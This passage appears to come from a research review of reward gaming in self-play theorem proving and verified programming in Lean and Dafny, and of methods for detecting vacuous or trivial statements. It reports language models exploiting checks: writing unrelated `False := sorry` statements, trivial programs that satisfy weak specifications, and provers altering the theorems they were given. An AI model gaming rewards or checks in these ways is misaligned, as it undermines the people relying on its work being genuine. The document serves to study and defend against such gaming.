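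These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues think that a challenger with no awareness of its own situation might not be able to design the best ones. In training, they observed a milder problem. With a basic prompt, the planted bugs collapsed into superficial one-line changes that gave the solver little to learn from. As remedies, they propose basing tasks on large and varied real-world data and keeping the challenger close to its initial instructions.

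### When passing a check is most of the reward

Research on related tasks shows what models learn when most of the reward comes from a mechanical check. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to translate informal problems into Lean statements. An output earned 1 if it compiled and another language model judged it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. The models did not have to prove the statements, so each one ended with `sorry`.

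When they removed the consistency check, the model quickly learned to give the same simple statement for every problem. One of the problems was to prove that a holomorphic function with constant imaginary part is constant. The output was:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The statement is unrelated to the problem, although its name has some connection. Without the consistency check, all of the model's outputs on the ProofNet benchmark compiled, but none was consistent with its source. With both checks, only about 36 per cent compiled. Without the compiler check, the model copied the English text of the problem into its answer, which passed the consistency check 75 per cent of the time but almost never compiled.

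A self-play conjecturer would earn no reward for `False`, because `False` has no proof. If the reward required only a proof, the conjecturer could earn it with `True`, which is just as easy to write. A difficulty reward excludes `True` as well, since every competent prover proves it every time. Each added requirement rules out the statement that was easiest to write, but the next easiest may still be empty.

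Verified programming is a closer parallel because the model's output must pass a proof check. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification has preconditions, marked `requires`, and postconditions, marked `ensures`. Every program satisfies `ensures true`. The precondition `requires false` corresponds to a contradictory hypothesis because it can never hold, so the program has nothing to satisfy.

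Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write specifications for existing programs. The reward has four parts:

| Requirement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a usable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies against the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects incorrect outputs | up to 0.50 |

The last part uses tests made by running the program and altering its result. For example, a program that returns the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] should return 5, and the altered results include 14, 100 and 3. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but allows 14 and 100. One that also requires the result to be an element of the list rejects all three.

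Without a special rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 from the first three parts of the reward, even though it rejects no incorrect output. A serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns only 0.20. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to vacuous specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. Otherwise, they explain, the model might learn to prefer these and need many updates to find specifications that are both informative and verifiable. The literal forms are easy to recognize, but an equivalent such as `ensures m == m` would still earn 0.50 if the check missed it.

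Their experiments removed other parts of the reward but not this rule, so the only support for it is the arithmetic. The results show why the reward needs both verification and tests. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the full reward led to specifications that rejected 22 per cent of the incorrect outputs on average, against 19 per cent without the test component. Removing the verification component instead raised the figure to 29 per cent, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning, because the model had learned to reject test cases without keeping its specifications provable.

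In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) studied the reverse task, in which the model receives a specification and writes the program. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny and held back another 265 for validation. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A separate check gave 0 to any output that altered the specification or turned off verification.

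The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems, which the training program had logged throughout the run, and found that some of the programs did almost nothing. One problem, about packing cowbells, had a specification that required only a non-negative result:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's program set the result to 0, and Dafny correctly verified it. In another problem, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called it. This is like proving an instance of a library lemma by citing the lemma.

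Five problems are enough to show how a model can earn reward this way, but too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from it. Tan then took the full benchmark the problems came from and used a language model to screen out tasks with unfaithful specifications, leaked answers or very low difficulty, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower reward is consistent with widespread exploitation in the first run, but the new run also used a different mix of problems and a different output format, so the comparison doesn't show how much exploitation there was.

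In Tan's experiment, the model could exploit only the weak specifications it encountered in the dataset. A self-play conjecturer writes the statements itself, so it could supply the prover with more and more weak ones.

All of these exploits concern what the statement requires, not how the system checks proofs. A fault in checking would be, for example, accepting a file in which the model has changed the theorem or added an axiom. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) uses a separate legality check to try to catch such changes.

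### Is "gaming" the right word?

One objection to the word "gaming" is that it suggests a player looking for loopholes, whereas training only makes a conjecturer more likely to write the kinds of statement that earned reward before. On this view, empty conjectures make up a growing share of the output because optimization gradually shifts the conjecturer toward them.

Some changes in self-play look like ordinary drift. In Dong and Ma's early experiments, the conjectures narrowed after several iterations to mostly algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the large proportion of inequality problems in LeanWorkbook. An algebraic conjecture can be a good one, so this narrowing isn't evidence that the conjecturer exploited the reward.

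But Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming doesn't mention intention, and OpenAI's boat met it without understanding racing. Tan takes a similar view of the Dafny results, arguing that the verifier reward did not fail, because training optimized "exactly the formal objective it was given". "Gaming" therefore refers to a mismatch between the objective and its purpose, which optimization can exploit without a plan.

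The objection is more useful as a reminder that not every change during training is a response to the reward. To see the difference in a simple model, let e be the share of empty conjectures among those generated in a round. Suppose the training program keeps a fraction a of the empty conjectures and a fraction b of the others, and the conjecturer learns to reproduce the kept mixture exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds that a conjecture is empty, e / (1 − e), by a/b.

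A small advantage can grow quickly. If 0.1 per cent of conjectures are empty at the start and a/b = 1.2, about 86 per cent are empty after 48 rounds, the length of STP's Lean run. If a = b, the reward has no systematic effect on the share, and any change must come from chance, the seeds or some other part of the training.

In real training, the prover also learns, and after practice on one type of hidden contradiction it should find that type more often. The solve rate then rises, a falls, and the advantage may disappear. Whether empty conjectures keep spreading depends on whether the conjecturer can find new ways to hide contradictions as fast as the prover learns to detect the old ones. The clause-joining method suggests that at least some of these ways are easy to extend.

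The model also gives researchers a way to tell gaming from drift in an actual run. They could label a sample of generated conjectures and compare the proportion of empty ones before and after the reward filter. A consistently higher proportion after the filter across rounds would be evidence that the reward favours empty conjectures. They could also run the same loop with a frozen conjecturer, whose output changes only if its prompts do.

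By definition, producing vacuous statements is gaming only if the reward favours it and it misses the intended outcome. A vacuous statement that gives the prover useful practice partly achieves that outcome, but the reward may stay just as high once the practice no longer helps. Whether the behaviour is gaming therefore depends on what the prover gains as well as on the statement's content.

Whether the problem is gaming or drift affects the choice of remedy. When the conjectures narrowed to fewer topics, Dong and Ma gave more weight to those that resemble the unproved statements in the dataset. They argue that if the reward scored each conjecture separately, the best strategy could be to write only a very narrow range of statements. Their reweighting addresses the balance of topics, but an empty conjecture about number theory can resemble an unproved number theory statement as closely as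 a substantive one does.

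## How can contradictory hypotheses be detected?

The most direct way to show that a statement's hypotheses contradict each other is to prove `False` from them. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) described this test as a way to clean machine-translated statements, and pipelines that produce Lean training data have used it since. Other tests re-run a finished proof with a different goal, search for values that satisfy the hypotheses, or rely on a language model's judgement.

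### Replacing the conclusion with False

Xin and colleagues collected 869,659 problems from high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions, and had a language model translate them into Lean. Some of the translations had proofs only because their hypotheses were inconsistent. One example was:

```
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
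    θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3
```

The hypothesis `h₀` makes three claims about every complex number z. To test the statement, Xin and colleagues kept the hypotheses, changed the conclusion to `False`, and gave the result to their prover. A one-line proof is enough:

```
by simpa using h₀ 1
```

Here `h₀ 1` substitutes 1 for z, which gives 1 = −1 among other things, and `simpa` simplifies this to `False`.

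Correcting the quantifier would not remove the contradiction, because no single z satisfies all three equations. If z² = −1, then z⁶ = (−1)³ = −1, not 1. The conclusion is also wrong, because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3. Without `h₀`, the statement would be false for every θ that satisfies `h₁`. A prover can therefore prove the original statement only by using the contradiction.

Xin and colleagues discarded every statement for which the prover found a proof of `False`. This test and a separate filter based on quality grades left 712,073 statements. That total doesn't show how many statements each filter removed.

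When the test succeeds, the result is certain, because the kernel has checked a proof that the hypotheses are inconsistent. When it fails, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the prover may have missed the contradiction. Such misses matter in self-play because, with eight attempts per conjecture, the contradictions that earn the most reward on average are those the prover finds on about 26 per cent of attempts. If the prover does equally well with `False` as the goal, eight further attempts will all miss such a contradiction about 9 per cent of the time. If it finds the contradiction on only one attempt in eight, eight attempts will all miss it about 34 per cent of the time, and 32 attempts about 1.4 per cent. The test also takes a lot of compute, since it needs roughly as many proof attempts as the conjecture itself.

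The same pipeline's proof search also depends on the hypotheses being consistent. For each statement, Xin and colleagues search in parallel for a proof of the conclusion and a proof of its negation. They stop when either search succeeds, reasoning that the other can't then be proved. But if the hypotheses are contradictory, both can be proved. Because the prover trains on both kinds of proof, a vacuous statement that gets past the filter can enter the training data with either its original conclusion or the negated one. The two proofs together would give a proof of `False` from the hypotheses, but the search stops after the first.

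The position of a hypothesis matters too. The same claim can appear before or after the colon:

```
theorem before (x : ℤ) (h : x < 0 ∧ x > 0) : x = 17

theorem after (x : ℤ) : x < 0 ∧ x > 0 → x = 17
```

Replacing everything after the colon with `False` works for `before`, where the contradictory hypotheses are in front of the colon. In `after`, the replacement deletes them, leaving the unprovable claim that `False` holds for every integer x. A filter must first move the premises of such implications in front of the colon. Some benchmark statements have this form, including a ProverBench problem about an equation in two integers, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues examine for other errors.

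### What later pipelines do

Some later pipelines replace the trained prover with methods that need less compute. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use two standard tactics, `omega` and `simp`, to try to refute the hypotheses. This finds contradictions such as x < 0 and x > 0, but is unlikely to find one that depends on a well-chosen substitution or a lemma. A separate checker looks for variables that range over an empty type, such as `Fin 0`, Lean's type of natural numbers below 0. Such a variable makes a statement vacuous even without explicit hypotheses.

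Other pipelines use a language model. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts the model to look for contradictory hypotheses in a goal, such as assuming both n = 0 and n = 1. The prompt describes such goals as "vacuously true but practically unprovable", which is misleading because they are easy to prove once the prover notices the contradiction. They also arise routinely in proofs by cases, for the cases that cannot occur, so a filter that applied the prompt literally would reject some harmless steps.

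*MathlibLemma* (2026) presents a pipeline that generates missing lemmas for Mathlib. To remove false and nonsensical statements, a language model labels each candidate "correct" or "wrong" before any proof search. A lemma with contradictory hypotheses is formally correct, so a model that applied the labels literally would label it "correct".

*Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of formalized graduate algebra problems, uses text patterns and simple queries on the parsed statement. The patterns include conclusions that are just `True` and claims such as "there exists an x such that `True`". These checks quickly catch empty conclusions, but whether two hypotheses conflict usually depends on their meaning, not their syntax.

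### Replacing the goal in a finished proof

Mei and Douglas use another test on a finished proof. They replace the statement's goal with an opaque proposition, one that Lean can't unfold or simplify, and check whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the goal.

The integer example from earlier shows why this reveals a contradiction:

```
theorem opaque_test (Q : Prop) (x : ℤ)
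    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : Q := by omega

theorem gives_false (x : ℤ)
    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : False :=
  opaque_test False x h1 h2
```

The first theorem holds for any proposition Q, so setting Q to `False` gives the second. Conversely, hypotheses that prove `False` also prove every Q. The opaque-goal test and the False-substitution test therefore check for the same logical fact, but the opaque-goal test has the advantage of needing only one more compilation and no new proof search.

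The proof must be complete, because a proof ending in `sorry` appears to work for any goal. The test can also flag legitimate impossibility theorems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem stated with `False` as its conclusion.

If the old proof fails to compile, the hypotheses may still be contradictory. Both of these theorems are vacuous, but their proofs fail with an opaque goal:

```
theorem miss1 (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x = 17 := by
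  have h3 : x = 17 := by omega
  exact h3

theorem miss2 (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x < 5 :=
  lt_trans h1 (by norm_num)
```

The proof of `miss1` depends on the contradiction, but its last line supplies a proof of x = 17, which doesn't match a goal of Q. The proof of `miss2` doesn't use the contradiction, because it combines x < 0 with 0 < 5 and never refers to `h2`.

This test suits self-play better than most settings because every conjecture that earns a difficulty reward already has a finished proof. There are often several proofs, and if any of them compiles with an opaque goal, the statement is vacuous. A shorter proof of `miss1` that used `omega` directly would compile with an opaque goal.

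### Earlier versions in hardware and software verification

Engineers met the same problem in model checking, which automatically checks whether a hardware or software design has a given property. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a system that never produces a request and so satisfies the property "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994. In 1997, researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

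An early definition calls a property vacuous if it contains a part that could be replaced by any other formula without changing the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik note that if that part occurs only once, one check with either "true" or "false" in its place is enough. In the request example, the check replaces "an acknowledgment follows" with "false", and the property becomes "no request ever occurs". If the system satisfies this stronger property, it satisfies the original only vacuously. In Lean, a statement's conclusion also occurs once, so a test with `False` covers every possible conclusion. A model checker can in principle always settle the question for a finite system, but a search for a Lean proof may never end.

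Some people found vacuity warnings less useful than the IBM researchers did. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem.

Program verifiers have a check similar to the opaque-goal test. A post by Dafny (2023) describes an option that warns when the verifier completes a proof without using the goal. In the post's example, a program calls a method that has an incorrect specification and no implementation. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) detects contradictory assumptions using unsatisfiable cores. To prove a goal, such a verifier typically adds the goal's negation to the assumptions and has a solver derive a contradiction. The unsatisfiable core is a subset of these facts that is already contradictory. If the core doesn't include the negated goal, the assumptions in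 it are contradictory on their own.

### Finding values that satisfy the hypotheses

A single example can show that hypotheses are consistent. For the LeanWorkbook inequality with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, it takes one line:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

An example that satisfies all the hypotheses is a counterexample to the statement that the False-substitution test tries to prove. A filter can therefore search for both a proof and an example, and finding either one determines whether the hypotheses are contradictory.

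Tools for finding counterexamples can help detect contradictory hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' counterexample checker tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10, looking for values that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the conclusion. The same search could ignore the conclusion and look only for values that satisfy the hypotheses, and finding any would show that the hypotheses are consistent. Isabelle has long had two counterexample tools. Quickcheck tests statements on random values, and Nitpick uses a solver to look for small finite counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that such techniques remain hard to adapt to systems like Lean, which have richer types.

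An example that satisfies the hypotheses may show only that they hold in a degenerate case. In the benchmark problem about an increasing sequence, for instance, only one-term sequences satisfy the hypotheses.

Examples that satisfy the hypotheses are hardest to produce when the hypotheses are about infinite objects. If a statement assumes a complete list of the zeros of some function, an example has to include a proof that the list is complete, which may be harder than proving the theorem. A hypothesis may also assert that an unsettled conjecture has a counterexample. Finding an example would then disprove the conjecture, and proving `False` from the hypothesis would prove the conjecture.

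No program can decide for every hypothesis whether it is contradictory. For example, a hypothesis can be that a given polynomial with integer coefficients equals zero at some integers, which is satisfiable exactly when the equation has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations. An exhaustive search will eventually find a solution if one exists, but if Lean's logic is consistent, some equations have no solution and no proof in Lean that they have none. This limit probably doesn't affect most conjectures in self-play, where the practical obstacle is search time.

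The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it requires | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove `False` from the hypotheses | Several proof attempts | The hypotheses conflict | Contradictions that the prover can't find |
| Re-run a proof with an opaque goal | A finished proof and one compilation | The hypotheses conflict | Proofs that name the goal or don't use the conflict |
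| Find satisfying values | A search, and a proof that the values fit | The hypotheses are consistent | Examples that are large, infinite or hard to verify |
| Ask a language model | One or more model calls | Nothing for certain | Conflicts that the model overlooks |

A filter that combines these methods will still leave some statements undecided. Keeping them all lets through the contradictions that are hardest to detect, some of which may earn a high reward, while dropping them all loses conjectures whose hypotheses are consistent but concern objects for which examples are hard to construct.

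### Two contradictions in published formalizations

The CombiBench problem about periodic words comes from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An infinite word W of the letters a and b has a shortest period N greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W, and the task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist. In the early Lean version, the hypothesis that no N′ below N is a period mistakenly includes N′ = 0.

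Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model-generated proof that uses this mistake:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. N is larger than that, so 0 < N.
2. The hypothesis therefore applies to N′ = 0, and gives that 0 is not a period of W.
3. But W(z + 0) = W(z) for every position z, so 0 is a period of W.
4. These two facts contradict each other, and the theorem follows.

Ubiquitous words don't appear in the proof, so the model received credit for an Olympiad-level problem without doing any of its combinatorics. Both mechanical tests would detect the contradiction, because steps 1 to 3 already prove `False` and the last step works for any goal.

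Mei and Douglas's Fresnel example comes from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online handbook. The Lean version assumed a list of every zero of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant of the complex plane, ordered by strictly increasing real part instead of absolute value.

The contradiction comes from a symmetry. If x + iy is a zero of C, so is its mirror image y + ix. C has zeros in the first quadrant with x large and y arbitrarily close to 0. Their mirror images are also in the first quadrant and have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first on the list.

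Repairing the Lean hypothesis requires changing "real part" to "absolute value" and leaving mirror images out of the list, for example by including only zeros with x > y. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a list containing both can't be in strictly increasing order of absolute value.

This statement passed a check designed to keep a model from reading its own expectations into the code. One language model translated the Lean statement into English without seeing the comments, and another compared the translation with the handbook. Every other method in Mei and Douglas's comparison also judged the statement faithful. Noticing the symmetry takes some knowledge, but the difference between "real part" and "absolute value" is visible in the text. The proof also compiled, and only the vacuity check, which includes the opaque-goal test, flagged the statement.

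However, this doesn't show how often the vacuity check would find a new contradiction, because Mei and Douglas developed it in response to a conflict that a review of the proof had already revealed.

### Mechanical checks compared with model judges

Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity check with a semantic check and a numerical check. The semantic check includes the comparison through English and a direct inspection by GPT-5.5, and the numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. They flag a statement if any check finds a problem. They compared this combination with GPT-5.5 alone, among other methods, on three datasets that contain both correct and incorrect translations, including their own set of 471 statements, mostly about special functions.

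| Dataset | Accepted statements that were wrong: combined checks | Accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged: combined checks | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas's own | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

On Mei and Douglas's own dataset, the combined checks accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong, while GPT-5.5 accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. However, the combined checks also flagged nearly half of the correct statements. Mei and Douglas consider this acceptable because auditing agents can sort out the false alarms. A self-play filter that discarded flagged statements without auditing them would lose many more correct ones.

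Part of the improvement follows from the design, because the combination includes an inspection by GPT-5.5 and so should catch nearly everything that GPT-5.5 catches alone, plus whatever the other checks add. The dataset also favours the method, since it includes 100 statements from the project's own log of errors, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those errors.

These results provide little evidence about contradictory hypotheses in particular. The most relevant part of the comparison is a group of 20 statements to which Mei and Douglas deliberately added impossible hypotheses. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 flagged 19, and the vacuity check flagged none.

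The likely explanation for that result is that the opaque-goal test needs a finished proof, and Mei and Douglas don't list the altered statements among those that had one. Even with a proof, the test might have missed them, because a true theorem's original proof still works after an impossible hypothesis is added and doesn't use that hypothesis. The same is true in `miss2`. The test works best when the contradiction is the only practical way to prove the conclusion, as it was for the Fresnel zeros.

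Many of the vacuity check's false alarms arise because it also flags statements that simple tactics such as `rfl` or `simp` can prove. It flagged 23 statements on Beyond Compilation, 10 of them wrongly, and 4 on ProofNet, 3 of them wrongly. Neither dataset includes proofs, so the opaque-goal test could not run. All of these flags came from the simple tactics and are therefore not evidence against the opaque-goal test.

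Cost may determine which checks are practical for a large training run. The vacuity check used no paid model calls, whereas direct inspection by GPT-5.5 cost about 3.6 cents per statement. At that price, judging the 3.6 million conjectures from Dong and Ma's Lean run would cost about $130,000. Compiling millions of proofs a second time also takes compute, but it uses the same system that first checked them.

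Self-play also rules out the combined method's comparison of a statement with its source, but a model can still look for conflicting hypotheses. The planted examples suggest that a good model would catch many obvious conflicts, though the Fresnel example suggests it could miss one that depends on a less obvious mathematical fact.

### How common are contradictory hypotheses?

Benchmark audits only loosely bound the share of statements with contradictory hypotheses. In *Ground False*, An, Min and colleagues (2026) audited 367 ProofNet statements and found 104 false and another 100 unfaithful to their source but not false. The false statements can't be vacuous, because a statement is false only if some case satisfies its hypotheses and violates its conclusion. Using the audit's labels, Mei and Douglas class 75 of the 204 faulty statements as stronger than their source, 55 as weaker and 64 as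 neither, and the other 10 have an ambiguous or incorrect source. A vacuous statement claims less than its source, so it would most naturally be among the 55 weaker ones, which make up 15 per cent of the dataset. That group also includes milder faults, such as an unnecessary hypothesis, so the share with contradictory hypotheses is probably lower.

Across 13 benchmark versions, Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 398 findings with a formal certificate of unprovability or vacuity. Of these, 199 concern added axioms and 79 are counterexamples. Their table has no separate column for contradictory hypotheses.

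Statements with contradictory hypotheses can also enter self-play through the target set. Bailey and colleagues cleaned theirs with a prompt that told a language model to count such statements as solvable. This is logically correct, since they have proofs, but it leaves vacuous targets in the set. Their conjecturer receives unsolved targets as seeds, so it could be given a vacuous statement whose contradiction the prover hasn't yet found. How often this happens is unknown.

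No one appears to have published a measured rate of vacuous conjectures from a trained self-play conjecturer, and theory doesn't supply one either. Chen and Li's framework starts from the set of all theorems, which includes provable statements with contradictory hypotheses.

Researchers could use the logs of an existing run to estimate what share of proved conjectures are vacuous. Applying the opaque-goal test to every accepted proof would give a lower bound, and searching for examples that satisfy the hypotheses would give an upper bound. If 3 per cent of proved conjectures had a proof that worked for any goal, and 90 per cent had a satisfying example, the true share would be between 3 and 10 per cent.

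## How are instances of known lemmas screened out?

An instance of a known lemma has consistent hypotheses and a true conclusion, so Lean finds no logical defect in it. A filter can only measure how easy the statement is to prove. One common test runs tactics that need little compute on the statement, another searches the library for a lemma that proves it, and a third drops statements that the current prover proves too often.

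### Cheap tactics, library search and solve rates

In the test that takes the least compute, the program puts a standard tactic, usually `rfl`, `simp` or `aesop`, where the proof should go, compiles the file with a time limit, and rejects the statement if the proof works. `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing. `simp` rewrites the goal with specially tagged library lemmas until nothing more changes. `aesop` searches through combinations of registered rules and calls `simp` along the way.

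This test catches x / (x − x) = 0, which `simp` proves on its own. It probably misses the LeanWorkbook theorem 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², because none of the three tactics does the algebra that `nlinarith` does.

For the library search, Lean has a command called `exact?`. It looks for a single lemma whose conclusion matches the goal and tries to meet the lemma's conditions from the hypotheses at hand. Both of these statements are instances of `sq_nonneg`, the lemma about squares:

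```
theorem inst (x y : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (x^3 - 7*x*y + 2)^2

theorem expanded (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x^2 - 6*x + 9
```

The search should catch `inst` however long the expression inside the square is, because the goal still has the form 0 ≤ (something)². It will probably miss `expanded`, which is (x − 3)² multiplied out, because the goal no longer matches the lemma's pattern, although `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 3)]` proves it in one line.

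The solve-rate test needs no extra proof attempts in self-play, since the reward already uses the solve rate. The program drops any statement that the prover proves more often than some cut-off. A capable prover would prove `expanded` on almost every attempt, so this test catches it. But it can miss an instance of a lemma that the prover rarely remembers. Mathlib contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, so the following is a one-line theorem:

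```
theorem flt3 : FermatLastTheoremFor 3 := fermatLastTheoremThree
```

If the prover produces the lemma's name in only one of eight attempts, this statement has a solve rate of 1/8, and the conjecturer earns a high difficulty reward for copying a library theorem. The `exact?` tactic would find the lemma directly.

### LeanConjecturer

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) combined a library search with an automation test. Its pipeline turns a Mathlib file into new conjectures.

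1. The program gives a file to OpenAI's o3 model and asks for as many new theorems as possible that are "similar but not identical" to those in the file. The model writes only statements, without proofs or imports.

2. The program adds the imports itself and copies the variable declarations and namespaces from the Mathlib file. This avoids many of the errors that models make when they write whole Lean files, such as importing libraries that don't exist.

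3. Lean compiles each statement with `sorry` as the proof. The statement is valid if Lean's only message is the warning about `sorry`.

4. The program runs `exact?` with Mathlib and the earlier conjectures available. If the command finds a proof, the statement isn't novel.

5. The program runs `aesop`. If the tactic fails, the statement counts as non-trivial.

6. The valid, novel conjectures go into a new file, which becomes the input for the next round. The process stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if a round produces nothing new.

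Onda and colleagues ran this on 40 Mathlib files, and 25 of them were still yielding new conjectures at the 15-round limit.

| Stage | Conjectures left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 | – |
| Valid | 10,950 | 1,339 |
| Novel | 4,130 | 6,820 |
| Non-trivial | 3,776 | 354 |

The library search removed 62 per cent of the valid conjectures, and `aesop` removed only 9 per cent of those that remained. `aesop` could also have proved many of the statements that the search had already removed, so its lower figure doesn't show that it is a weak test. The 6,820 rejected statements include theorems already in Mathlib, instances of Mathlib lemmas and repeats of earlier conjectures, but Onda and colleagues don't say how many of each.

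Not all of the 3,776 survivors, about a third of the valid conjectures, are theorems. A false statement passes both tests because neither `exact?` nor `aesop` can prove it. One training experiment gives a rough idea of how many conjectures have proofs. It used 192 conjectures about the interior and closure of sets, which the pipeline had generated and nobody had checked for truth. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 47 of them with 128 attempts each, and 50 after further training. The other 142 were false or too hard for it.

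Some of the conjectures with proofs are close to empty. The interior of a set A is the largest open set inside it, and its closure is the smallest closed set that contains it. One of the published examples, here with a shortened proof, is:

```
theorem closure_interior_subset_closure (A : Set X) :
    closure (interior A) ⊆ closure A := closure_mono interior_subset
```

The proof combines two Mathlib lemmas, one stating that the interior of A lies inside A and the other that taking closures preserves inclusion. `exact?` looks for one lemma at a time, which probably explains why this statement passed the novelty test.

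Another example assumes that A is semi-open, meaning that A lies inside the closure of its interior. It concludes that the interior of A lies inside the interior of the closure of A, which is true of every set, so the assumption is unnecessary.

These examples may not all have passed the `aesop` test, because Onda and colleagues deliberately kept conjectures in the prover's training data even if `aesop` could prove them. They used the test to judge the conjectures' quality.

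Earlier conjectures enter Lean's context with `sorry` in place of a proof, so `exact?` can use them like any other theorem. If one of them is a false general claim, the novelty test will reject true instances of it as already known.

Since o3 received no reward for its conjectures, these counts describe an untrained conjecturer. A trained one could write more or fewer instances of known lemmas, depending on its reward.

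### The conjecture-and-prove loop

A few months later, the same six authors published *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that proves its conjectures as it goes. They again used o3, this time as both conjecturer and prover. They started from a short file that defines semi-open sets and two similar notions, α-open and pre-open sets. The file calls them P1, P2 and P3 to keep the model from recalling published results.

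In each round, the conjecturer reads the current library and writes new statements. The program runs `exact?` on each valid statement, with access to Mathlib, the library and the conjectures already accepted. It doesn't run a separate test with `aesop`. The prover then gets up to 16 attempts at each surviving conjecture and receives Lean's error messages after each failure. Proved theorems go into the library with their proofs, and both models can read them in later rounds.

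Kasaura and colleagues compared this with a simpler loop in which the model writes a statement and its proof together. They ran each version 20 times with the same budget of 14 million tokens. The simpler loop produced an average of 328 theorems per run, compared with 106 for the full loop. But only the full loop found the theorem they were hoping for, that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open, and it did so in 5 runs.

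They explain the difference with a short calculation. Let w be the probability that the model writes a given statement and p the probability that one proof attempt succeeds. The simpler loop produces the theorem at a rate proportional to wp. With up to N attempts per statement, and ignoring the effect of the growing library, the rate is proportional to

w × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

Suppose the model is equally likely to write an easy theorem with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.05. In the simpler loop, the easy theorem appears 18 times as often as the hard one. With N = 16, the hard theorem's chance of being proved rises to 0.56 and the easy one's to almost 1. The easy theorem then appears only 1.8 times as often.

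Repeated attempts therefore reduce the share of easy theorems without rejecting any. They don't distinguish a deep theorem from a well-disguised instance of a library lemma, because the formula uses only p.

### GAR

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, relied on the solve rate without any automation test or library search. Their conjecturer, which they call a statement fuser, receives two problems in English from a collection of 793,243 and combines them into one harder problem. Another model translates the result into Lean, and the prover makes 16 attempts at it. The fuser's reward is

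(1 − s)(1 − m) if s > 0, and 0 if s = 0,

where s is the solve rate and m is the share of attempts in which the prover altered the statement.

Two rules keep easy problems out. The fuser's reward includes the factor 1 − s, as in the basic difficulty reward, so the reward is small for statements that the prover usually proves. The prover also trains only on statements with a solve rate above 0 and no higher than 0.5, which excludes any easy problems the fuser still writes.

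The factor 1 − m addresses another route to easy problems, in which the prover replaces the given theorem with a simpler one and proves that instead. Wang and colleagues tracked the share of theorems that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 attempts. When they removed the penalties for altering statements from both models' rewards, this share rose from 43 to 74 per cent over five measurements. With the penalties, it stayed below 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues chose a mild penalty over a ban because the alterations come from the prover's ability to correct itself, which they wanted to keep.

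The fuser produced harder problems as training went on. At each iteration, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 new statements and gave them to the original, untrained prover. Its average success rate fell from 29 per cent on the first batch to 8 per cent on the fifth, whereas the trained prover stayed at 20 per cent or above. This is good evidence that the reward discourages problems that are easy to prove. However, the success rate could have fallen because the problems were deeper, because they were longer, or because they were better-disguised instances of known lemmas. Wang and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

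### Quality grades

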